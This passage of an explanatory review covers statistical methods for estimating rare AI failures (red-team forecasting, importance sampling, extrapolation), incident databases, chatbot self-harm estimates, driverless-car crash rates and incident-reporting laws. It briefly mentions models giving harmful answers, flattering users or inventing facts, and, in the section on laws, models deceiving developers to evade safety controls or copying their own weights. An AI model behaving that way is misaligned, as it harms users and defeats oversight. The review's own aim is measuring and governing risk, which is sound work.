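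| Number of queries | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

The slope is uncertain because it is fitted to only ten points. If the exponent shrank to three quarters of its previous value with each tenfold increase in queries from 1,000 onwards, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 1 in 178. If it shrank to three fifths, the forecast would be 1 in 28. The method gives no margin of error, and Jones and colleagues list adding one as a future improvement.

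#### What the forecasts got right

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries seeking information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from small subsets of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results in much larger subsets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

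They compared the method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Across a wider range of test sizes, the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst query's risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Since 34 percent is less than half, the Gumbel-tail method leans towards overestimates. Underestimates matter more here because they make a system look safer than it is.

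In the same worst-query experiments, 72 percent of the Gumbel-tail forecasts fell within a factor of ten, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same set of forecasts, the remaining 28 percent must have missed by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. An error of that size, such as confusing 1 in a billion with 1 in a trillion, may matter little at small scale but would matter a great deal to a company that planned to answer a billion such queries.

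The experiments also simplified what counts as harm. In most of them, the elicitation probability was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated from a model's word probabilities without sampling any answers. This calculation ignores other sentences that could convey the same information. A smaller experiment sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Its forecasts for the riskiest query were off by a factor of only about 1.5 on average, and three times out of four they correctly predicted whether that query would succeed more than half the time.

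Jones and colleagues used models from 2024, mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, which are now old. The mathematics does not depend on the model, but the ten highest scores may lie on a straight line for some models and not for others. Someone would have to check this again on current systems, especially agents, whose harmful behaviour may take many steps.

#### The same kinds of queries

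The Gumbel-tail method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a developer could draw test queries from past usage or a small beta test. That seems reasonable for ordinary users of an established product, but much less reasonable for attackers, who change their queries when the old ones fail, or for a new product that people have not yet learned to use.

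Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful query could shift its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. They had another model rewrite 309 harmful queries in 25 ways each, with no attempt to get past safeguards, and estimated the probability for every version. For one query, the estimate for the model Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to about 1 in 700 with the riskiest rewrite. A test set with one wording per query would miss most of this variation.

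They then forecast the risk of unseen queries from the estimates. If a share F(τ) of queries has an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

Forecasts from 30 percent of the 7,725 rewrites agreed well with the results in the other 70 percent. But the split was random, so nearly every query in the larger part must have had a reworded version in the smaller part, and the larger part was only about 2.3 times as big. The experiment supports the formula but doesn't test forecasts at deployment scale or for new kinds of queries.

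Jones and colleagues believe their method could go beyond the three orders of magnitude they tested, because a forecast for billions of queries would extend the line on their graph only a little further. But a billion queries is six orders of magnitude more than 1,000, and the queries themselves would probably change over that range.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains the agent so that its failures are easier to forecast. It splits each set of training tasks into a small part, from which it makes an extreme-value forecast, and a large part that stands in for deployment. If this works, developers can train for the straight line instead of only hoping to find it. The forecast could still be wrong for tasks unlike those in training.

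### Rarer outputs to the same query

Both kinds of forecast become harder when the probabilities in the test are themselves too small to measure. If testers sample n answers to a query and the chance of harm is p, they expect np harmful answers, and the standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is about

1 / √(np)

To bring this down to 10 percent, they need about 100 harmful answers. If the rate is one in a million, they would have to sample about 100 million answers to a single query.

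Importance sampling reduces the number by taking the answers from a different model, called the proposal, that produces harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts for less, in proportion to how much more likely the proposal was to write it. For k answers x_1 to x_k, the estimate is

p ≈ (1/k) × sum of h(x_i) × P_target(x_i) / P_proposal(x_i)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a safe one, and P_target and P_proposal are the probabilities that the two models give to that exact answer. Suppose the original model writes some harmful answer once in a million times and the proposal writes it once in ten. Each occurrence has a weight of 1 in 100,000. If 100 of 1,000 answers from the proposal are harmful, the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. A thousand answers have done the work of 100 million.

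The savings depend on how closely the proposal's harmful answers resemble the original's. Suppose the original model also gives a second kind of harmful answer, nine times as common as the first, but the proposal produces it only once in 100,000 answers. The true rate is now 10 in a million. In about 99 percent of tests with 1,000 answers, the second kind never appears, and the estimate is about one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining 1 percent, it appears with a huge weight, and the estimate is about 90 times the true rate. The method is unbiased, meaning these errors cancel out on average, but a tester who runs it once will most likely get the low figure and see nothing in the results to suggest a problem.

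#### The tail-risk study

Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on 313 harmful queries and five open models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. For comparison, they first sampled 10,000 ordinary answers to each query. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the queries, but 74 percent of the queries produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0 to 27.1 percent.

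False alarms could account for part of that rise. With 10,000 answers per query, a judge that wrongly flags 1 safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63 percent of queries whose answers are all safe. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge and list its mistakes among their study's limitations. Importance sampling does not remove these errors, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, whether or not the flags are correct.

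For the proposal, they used a copy of each model altered to be more likely to give harmful answers. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but makes the copy less like the original, which increases the error. They therefore mixed the copy's word probabilities with the original's, or let the original take over partway through an answer. They used 10 percent of the queries to search for the combination of settings expected to give the smallest error, then applied it to all the queries.

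With 1,000 answers per query, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers. Angell and colleagues report the same accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough for rates of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery of the user and invented facts, which ordinary queries can bring out, and it saved the most samples where these were rarest.

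The comparison cannot confirm the very small estimates. A query with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 10 percent chance of producing any harm in 10,000 ordinary answers, and the comparison left out queries that produced none. A query that did produce harm would appear to have a rate of at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times its true rate. The study gives some estimates far below this range, such as 5 in a trillion for one query to Phi-4. That estimate might be right, or the altered copy might have missed the way Phi-4 would actually fail.

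Importance sampling in this form also needs the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Developers have these for their own models, but outside testers of a commercial chatbot usually do not. Angell and colleagues tested only single answers from models that do not reason at length before answering. They sketch an extension to conversations, which would multiply the importance weights from every turn and require a simulated user.

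#### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) estimate how often a safety-trained model fails by using the difference between the model before and after that training. They construct a series of hypothetical models by reversing the change that training made to word probabilities, then continuing past the original model until failures are common. They measure the failure rate there and extrapolate back to the trained model.

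The main example is a coding error. A model has to write a line of code that compares two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time, and it fails if it writes a plain comparison. Neither the original nor the trained model typically fails even once in 2,000 answers, so a tester cannot tell whether the training helped. Measuring both failure rates directly takes a few hundred thousand answers. At one point in the series, 124 of 1,024 answers (12 percent) failed.

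The extrapolation assumes that each step back towards the trained model divides the failure rate by the same factor. ALE estimates this factor from the word probabilities of the failed answers, so it requires labelled answers from only one point in the series. In this example, the trained model was 5.5 steps away. If each step divided the rate by 5, the 12 percent failure rate would fall to about 1 in 58,000, and if each step divided it by 6, to about 1 in 157,000. A modest error in the factor can therefore change the estimated failure rate nearly threefold.

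In 41 tests, 37 of ALE's estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements. With up to about 1,000 labelled answers, ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000. Testers need both versions of the model and the full word probabilities of each. Reichherzer and colleagues also used the same answers for importance sampling, which was more accurate than ALE for short code that could fail in only one way. For longer functions that could fail in several ways, importance sampling sometimes missed badly, because the less safe model did not always reproduce every kind of failure. ALE's extrapolation avoided these large misses.

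Another option is to estimate a rare event's probability in stages. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) expresses this probability as a product of conditional probabilities at rising score levels. If one case in ten reaches the first level, one in ten of those reaches the second, and so on through six levels, the final event has a probability of one in a million. At each stage, testers only need to observe a one-in-ten event. This only works if the score rises gradually towards the harmful result, which may not happen for some failures.

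*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) likewise offers a way to generate rare outputs and estimate their probability. They argue that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent at the scale of public use. As Angell and colleagues note, its experiments measured the readability of text from a small story-writing model, so the method's performance on harmful outputs is still unknown.

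A small set of queries can miss the risky ones altogether, even if the estimate for each query is precise. Rougher estimates for many more queries may be better.

Methods that make failures more common also carry a risk that ordinary sampling mostly avoids. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* points out that these methods deliberately cause many failures during the evaluation, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. An agent with access to real systems could do the damage that the test was supposed to estimate, whereas a harmful paragraph can stay on a tester's computer.

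## Why are incident counts not harm rates, and what would make them so?

Public records include some of the harm that AI systems cause once they are in public use. An incident enters the record only if somebody notices, describes and reports it. The number of entries therefore depends on how dangerous the systems are, how much people use them and how reliably incidents are recorded.

### How an event gets into a database

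The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues report that it held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and had received 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors happen to read an article about an incident and send it in, and human editors then decide whether it describes a new incident. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. If a few of the busiest contributors lost interest, the count could fall without any change in AI.

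The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. It takes clusters of news articles from a commercial news platform, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident) and unrelated stories. It held 9,218 incidents, about six times as many as the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap comes from duplicates, because articles about one event that appear more than four days apart can become separate entries. The monitor also picks up general articles that describe no particular event. Mengesha's group searched it for cases in which American chatbot users harmed themselves and found 77 matches for 2025. After the group removed duplicates and general articles, three remained.

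Even careful editors have trouble deciding what counts as one incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. An editor could list the scandal as one incident or as a separate incident for every family. The database's definition also covers alleged harm and near harm, so some entries describe events in which nobody was hurt.

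Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages on an incident's path into a database. As one example of a harm likely to go unlisted, they give a credit-scoring model that penalizes people from certain postcodes. The last column below shows hypothetical ways such a case might drop out at each stage.

| Stage | What has to happen | How the case could drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone is able to notice the harm | Applicants never see each other's scores |
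| Attribution | Someone recognizes an AI failure | A rejected applicant blames a low income |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | The lender deletes old scores |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | The lender's staff keep quiet |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | Only a local paper covers the story, in a language no contributor reads |
| Scope | The report fits the database's definition | An editor finds no specific event to list |

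The reporting probability is the chance that an event gets through all six stages. If half of the remaining events dropped out at each stage, 1 in 64 would reach the database. A fatal crash involving a driverless car gets through nearly every stage, while the credit case could fail at any of them. The mix of harms in a database can therefore differ greatly from the mix in the world.

### One report from a billion conversations

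We can write the expected number of reports as a product of four factors:

expected reports = exposure × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × reporting probability

Suppose people hold a billion conversations with a chatbot in a year. The chatbot fails in 1 conversation in 100,000, 1 failure in 100 causes harm, and 1 harmful event in 100 reaches the database:

10^9 × 10^−5 × 10^−2 × 10^−2 = 1

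There are 10,000 failures and 100 harmful events, and on average the database lists one of them. The harm rate is the product of the two middle factors, or 1 in 10 million conversations. Now suppose that one factor doubles the following year:

| What changes | Harmful events | Harm per 10 million conversations | Expected reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| People use the chatbot twice as much | 200 | 1 | 2 |
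| The chatbot fails twice as often | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Reporting is twice as likely | 100 | 1 | 2 |

The last three rows look the same in the database, although the system became more dangerous in only one of them. With numbers this small, an increase from one report to two might mean nothing. If the expected number is 1, there is a 26 percent chance of seeing two or more.

If harmful events occur independently and each has the same chance of reaching the database, the number of reports follows a Poisson distribution with mean E × f × h × r, where E is exposure, f the failure rate, h the chance that a failure causes harm and r the reporting probability. The distribution depends only on this product, so any two combinations of factors with the same product give every possible count the same probability. We can therefore estimate the product from the counts, but we cannot separate the factors,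 however many reports we collect.

If C is the expected count, the harm rate is

f × h = C / (E × r)

To turn a count into a rate, then, we need both the exposure and the reporting probability from some other source.

Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out when two periods are compared, which is true if the reporting probability stays the same. Suppose that reports double while exposure triples. The harm rate has fallen by a third if the reporting probability stayed constant, but it has risen by a third if that probability halved, perhaps because journalists lost interest in chatbot stories.

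### What red-team tests could supply

Red-team tests could supply the failure rate. In the billion-conversation example, an accurate failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would tell us that there were about 10,000 failures. One expected report would then imply that

h × r = 1 / 10,000

This still leaves a wide range of possibilities. At one extreme, every failure causes harm and the database lists 1 in 10,000 of them. At the other, only one event caused harm and the database lists it.

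Using a test result in this way also requires that the tested model and its safeguards be the ones people use, that the test conversations resemble ordinary ones or be weighted to match them, and that the judge's errors be small or corrected.

A less obvious assumption is that "failure" means the same thing in the failure rate and in the chance that a failure causes harm. Suppose 1 failure in 100 involves a user in crisis and always causes harm, while the other 99 are harmless. If the testers count every failure, the failure rate is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of harm is 1 percent. If they count only the crisis cases, the failure rate is 1 in 10 million and the chance of harm is 100 percent. An analyst who multiplies the second failure rate by the first chance of harm will underestimate the harm rate by a factor of 100.

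The chance that a failure causes harm depends on how people deploy the system, so a test of the model alone cannot measure it. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as the probability of failure, times the probability that a failure causes harm, times the average severity of the harm. They argue that the second factor rises with automation, because people have less chance to step in. Developers can influence it directly, for example by requiring a doctor to confirm a diagnosis. They also assume that harm only follows from a failure, which doesn't fit deliberate misuse, where a tool may do exactly what a criminal wants.

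Srivastava and Sah's main example shows how hard it is to work backwards from an outcome. In 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital 440 million dollars in 45 minutes. They assume a 0.9 chance that a failure would cause harm and a maximum loss of 500 million dollars, and conclude that the probability of failure was about 98 percent. With a maximum loss of a billion dollars, the same calculation would give 49 percent. We can't infer how likely the failure was from a single loss, or a chatbot's failure rate from a single count.

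### The chatbot self-harm estimate

Mengesha and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating harm and exposure separately for two periods. They begin with a question that specifies a subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe (SORT). In their main case, the subject is conversations between people in the United States and chatbots, and the opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging the harm or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

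The analyst then places the evidence for each estimate in one of four tiers. Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash filings. In Tier 2 the analyst combines several partial sources, and in Tier 3 experts suggest a plausible range. In Tier 4 the analyst gives no estimate, because the experts' range covers more than two orders of magnitude or the experts cannot agree.

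Incident databases provide only a lower bound on harm. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024, both suicides, and 12 for 2025. A language model estimated from the entries that they covered 2 harmful cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from two entries that were not about individual cases. One of them was about OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

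#### Where the millions come from

The main estimates use Tier 2 evidence. The group estimated exposure by taking the American share of ChatGPT's weekly users and scaling it up to include other chatbots. This gave about 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and the group applied this figure to both years.

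We can check the result roughly. If the number of users grew steadily between the group's figures, the weekly average was about 53 million in 2024 and 157 million in 2025:

53 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 4 million conversations

157 million × 0.0015 × 52 weeks ≈ 12 million conversations

The threefold rise in exposure therefore comes only from growth in the number of people using chatbots. The estimate would not reflect any change in how likely users are to bring up suicidal thoughts.

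To estimate harm, the group multiplied exposure by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests of its models. They used 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent for August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. For 2024 this gives 60 percent of 4 million, or 2.4 million harmful conversations. With steady growth, about 44 percent of the 2025 conversations took place by the end of July, 20 percent in the next two months and 36 percent after that:

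(0.44 × 60) + (0.20 × 20) + (0.36 × 8) ≈ 33 percent

A third of 12 million is the group's estimate of 4 million for 2025. Harm per conversation therefore fell to

(4 / 2.4) / (12 / 4) ≈ 0.56

of its earlier value. (The paper prints this as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which has the division upside down, but the conclusion is the same.)

The fall reflects the improvement in OpenAI's grades and is not an independent finding about harm in the real world. The group calculated harm from exposure, so dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of conversations, apart from its effect on how much weight each month receives. If the true number of conversations were ten times smaller in both years, the ratio would still be 0.56.

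The estimate also assumes that every other chatbot improved as much as ChatGPT. If other companies' chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and still gave bad responses 60 percent of the time, the overall share of bad responses would have been 42 percent rather than 33, and the ratio 0.70. Mengesha's group acknowledges this problem and points out that chatbots with personas, which are popular with teenagers, may behave quite differently.

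#### How sure is the direction?

The group sorts its results into four categories. If exposure is growing, the trend is "escalating" when harm per exposure rises and "mitigating" when it falls. If exposure is shrinking, the trend is "concentrating" when harm per exposure rises and "receding" when it falls. The self-harm case falls in the "mitigating" category.

The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor u, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent chance of lying between the estimate divided by u and the estimate multiplied by u. A program draws many random values from these ranges and counts how often each category comes up. With factors of 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, the weights were 58.6 percent mitigating, 31.6 percent unclassifiable and 9.8 percent escalating.

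Most of the unclassifiable weight comes from a final adjustment that penalizes a trend whose direction is uncertain. Without that adjustment, about 82 percent of the draws would have been mitigating.

These weights deserve only modest trust. The factors are rough judgments, and the program draws harm and exposure independently, even though the group calculated one from the other. An error in the number of users would affect both and mostly cancel out, so the program overstates the uncertainty from that error. It has no separate setting for the more serious uncertainty, which is whether OpenAI's grades apply to ordinary conversations.

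#### Cases that the group could not classify

In three other cases, the group decided that the evidence was too weak to classify the trend.

For cyberattacks on large financial firms, the main data came from Verizon's annual reports on data breaches. Recorded breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50, but breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The group attributes the fall mainly to noise and changes in who contributes data. Exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, including failed ones, which nobody knows because attackers don't disclose failed attempts.

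In 2024, the American Civil Liberties Union had documented two wrongful arrests that followed mistaken facial recognition matches. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches over several years, but state and local police make most searches, and nobody counts them systematically.

Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 to 73,000, but it is unclear how many involved deepfakes. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8 percent of consumer fraud victims complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, which would mean about 20 victims for every complaint. It is also unclear how many people received a deepfake investment offer and ignored it.

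Sometimes the information exists but it is unclear which unit to divide by. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives three possible units for hospitals: every output of an AI system, every decision a clinician makes in response to an output, and every patient encounter in which AI plays any part. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of outputs, so the same number of injuries could look negligible per output and alarming per encounter.

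For harms that are too private or diffuse for people to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies. Estimates would then no longer depend on how likely people are to report a harm. If the failure rate were 1 in 100,000, a company that graded a million randomly chosen conversations would find about 10 failures, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a factor of two. The company would still have to find out what happened to the users afterwards, which may be harder than grading the conversations.

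### Comparing incidents with usage

Another approach is to ask only whether incidents are growing faster than usage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, builds an index of incidents and an index of usage, each from several data series. The incident index averages generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and two series based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's records of enforcement and reports to authorities. The usage index includes the number of people using ChatGPT and Gemini, the number of messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on access to models, which is given double weight.

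Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew by a factor of 3.77 and the usage index by a factor of 19.26, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80 percent. Trout and colleagues tested this result by recalculating the ratio with one or two series left out at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions.

The test can reveal when a result depends on one unusual series, but it can't reveal a bias that affects several. Trout and colleagues suspect that the AI Incident Database misses more incidents as AI becomes routine and individual failures attract less coverage. A lower reporting probability would reduce the ratio just as safer systems would. If the reporting probability had halved for the whole index, the real fall would have been about 61 percent instead of 80.

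Company records could make the incident index grow too fast. A company that invests in detection will ban more accounts even if users behave no worse, and many of those bans stop harm before it happens. Trout and colleagues therefore argue that the true ratio may have fallen even further than they calculated.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the measures compared. Generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled over the two years while business spending on models grew about 25 times, so cases per dollar spent fell by 91 percent. In the only comparison within a single company, which covers 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions grew 5.1 times and ChatGPT messages 5.8 times, so actions per message fell by only about 12 percent.

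Trout and colleagues present the result as a direction of change, not an estimate of an incident rate. It seems well established that usage has grown faster than the number of publicly recorded incidents. It is much less certain that each use has become safer, because the record depends so heavily on which incidents get reported.

### Driverless cars, where someone records the miles

American companies have to report driverless-car crashes to the federal government, but they generally do not have to disclose how many miles the cars drive. This weakens Santoro's argument that the missing denominator is largely not a problem for driverless cars, alone among areas of AI, because regulators can divide crashes by miles. The numbers are still better than those for chatbots.

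Mengesha's group had to piece together the mileage from an industry association's estimates and Waymo's announcements. They divided 537 reported incidents in 2024 by about 57 million miles, and 1,021 in 2025 by about 187 million miles. The rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.5 incidents per million miles. The program gave "mitigating" a weight of 91 percent.

The 2025 mileage depends on Waymo's share of all driverless miles. One source suggested 49 percent and another 68 percent, and the group used the average. Using either figure alone would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 or 7.5, and both are lower than the earlier rate. A change in reporting may explain part of the fall. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* explains that, until the federal rules changed in 2025, even a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot could count as a crash.

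*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a 2026 paper, divided news-reported driverless-car incidents in the AI Incident Database by miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several places, not only California. The number of incidents rose slightly over time while the rate fell, but neither trend was statistically significant.

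#### Finding a fair human benchmark

A crash rate for driverless cars is easier to interpret alongside the rate for human drivers. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison appears to be *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Its human benchmark comes from state records of miles driven and police-recorded crashes. According to a summary by Human Progress, Waymo's injury crashes were less frequent than the human benchmark by 96 percent at intersections, 92 percent with pedestrians and 82 percent with cyclists. Waymo had driven 271.3 million such miles by June 2026, so the study covers about a fifth of that total.

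The human record is less complete than the driverless one, because people often don't tell the police about a crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body, estimates that police never hear about half of all human crashes and a third of those with injuries. Suppose police record 2 human injury crashes per million miles. If a third go unreported, the true rate is

2 / (1 − 1/3) = 3

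A driverless rate of 1 per million would be 67 percent lower than the corrected human rate, but only 50 percent lower than the uncorrected one.

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues made this kind of correction in an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles. They also adjusted the benchmark for vehicle and road type, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). They found that the rate of crashes with reported injuries was 80 percent lower and the rate of crashes reported to police was 55 percent lower.

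In a July 2026 study, the IIHS corrected in the other direction, removing minor events from the driverless total instead of adding unreported crashes to the human one. Its researchers reviewed 736 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22 percent would probably have been reported to police if a human had been driving. They could calculate a meaningful rate only for Waymo, because no other company had supplied its mileage. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes that would probably have been reported, in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers in the same cities.

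Without this step, the comparison could have come out the other way. Mengesha's group reports a rate of 9.4 per million miles, more than twice the human rate of 4.06. But the 9.4 figure includes every federal report from every company, and the human rate covers a different kind of event.

The IIHS result depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes would have been reported to the police. If they had counted 30 percent of Waymo's incidents instead of 22 percent, Waymo's rate would have been about 57 percent lower than the human rate instead of 68 percent lower. The two rates would have been equal if they had counted about 70 percent, so only a very large error in judgment would reverse the result. Chance matters less than this judgment, since with 64 crashes the 95 percent interval for the reduction runs from about 60 to 76 percent, if we treat the human rate as exact.

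The gap between Waymo's crash rate and the human rate also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. It was 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as reportable to police.

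Insurance claims offer a check that does not rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92 percent less frequent than for human drivers and property damage claims were 88 percent less frequent. Compared with newer cars that have driver assistance, the reductions were 90 and 86 percent. Not every crash leads to a claim, but crashes go unclaimed for different reasons than they go unreported to police, so it is reassuring that both sources show a reduction.

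For companies that do not publish their mileage, researchers can still compare the kinds of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that files federal reports. If intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, driverless cars are relatively better at avoiding those crashes than others, provided that the chance of reporting does not differ between crash types. But if a company's overall crash rate were high enough, its cars could still crash at intersections more often than human drivers do, even with a small share of intersection crashes.

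## How can a rate be estimated when only events above a threshold are recorded?

Laws in Europe and the United States now require some AI companies to report serious harm. These laws should make the record more complete, but only for harms above a threshold of severity. An analyst who knows the threshold can estimate how many events fell below it, but must assume how common small harms are compared with large ones.

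### What companies have to report

The EU's AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents". According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 3*, these are incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
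- serious harm to property or the environment

California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" at companies that develop the most advanced models. These include harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. Tampering with a model's weights, stealing them or losing control of a model counts if anyone dies or suffers bodily injury. The law also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mengesha and colleagues describe New York's RAISE Act as similarly narrow, limited to catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control at a handful of companies.

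| Law | Who reports | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | In practice, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |

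Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably has nothing to apply to until the rules that classify systems as high-risk take effect. The EU postponed those rules in June 2026, when it adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The final text postpones three sections of the Act on high-risk systems (Council of the European Union, 2026), and these include the classification rules, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so its own date didn't change. The classification rules start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and policing, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Guides written before the Omnibus give earlier dates.

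Even a complete set of these reports would not reflect a single clear threshold. The EU definition contains no numbers, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance in September 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline lists no final version. Two companies could therefore interpret "serious harm" differently and report different shares of the same kind of event.

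Some events above the threshold also go unrecorded. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, makers of AI medical devices have to report only infringements of fundamental rights, because other EU rules already cover deaths and injuries from medical devices. An analyst who used only the AI Act reports would miss those deaths. The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, so an incident that nobody notices never has to be reported.

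The number of reports can also differ from the number of incidents. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which is voluntary and helps providers of general-purpose AI comply with the Act, lets a company add similar incidents to its report on the first one if they occur within the reporting period. It also asks companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. Near misses do not need separate reports, and companies mention them only if they form a pattern connected to a serious incident.

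Researchers may not see the reports anyway. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither state law requires public disclosure.

### Estimating how many events fell below the threshold

Suppose a regulator requires companies to report every AI incident that causes more than 10,000 dollars of damage, and they all comply. In one year the regulator receives 200 reports. We want to know how many incidents caused at least 1,000 dollars of damage.

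The first step is to fit a probability distribution to the sizes of the recorded losses. Because the record is truncated at a threshold u, each recorded loss x contributes f(x) / P(X > u) to the likelihood, where X is the size of a loss and f is its density.

A common choice for damage of this kind is the Pareto distribution, in which large losses are rare but not as rare as under a bell curve. If the smallest loss is m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is

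P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

Among losses above the threshold, this becomes

P(X > x | X > u) = (u/x)^α

The minimum m has cancelled out. The recorded losses therefore tell us about the exponent α but nothing about where losses begin, so m has to come from somewhere else. The value of α that makes the likelihood largest is

α = n / [sum of ln(x_i / u)]

Suppose the 200 losses give an exponent of 1.2. In thousands of dollars, u is 10 and m is 1, so the share of losses that exceed the threshold is 10^(−1.2), or about 6.3 percent. Dividing the recorded count by this share gives the total:

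N = 200 / 0.063 ≈ 3,170

The standard error of the exponent is about α/√n, or 0.085, so its 95 percent interval runs from 1.03 to 1.37. Putting these values into the formula gives a range of about 2,160 to 4,650 incidents. This range treats the count of 200 as fixed. Allowing for chance variation in how many incidents cross the threshold widens it slightly, to between about 2,110 and 4,760.

The total is also sensitive to the smallest harm counted. Including incidents down to 500 dollars would give a total of about 7,280, if the Pareto curve continued that far.

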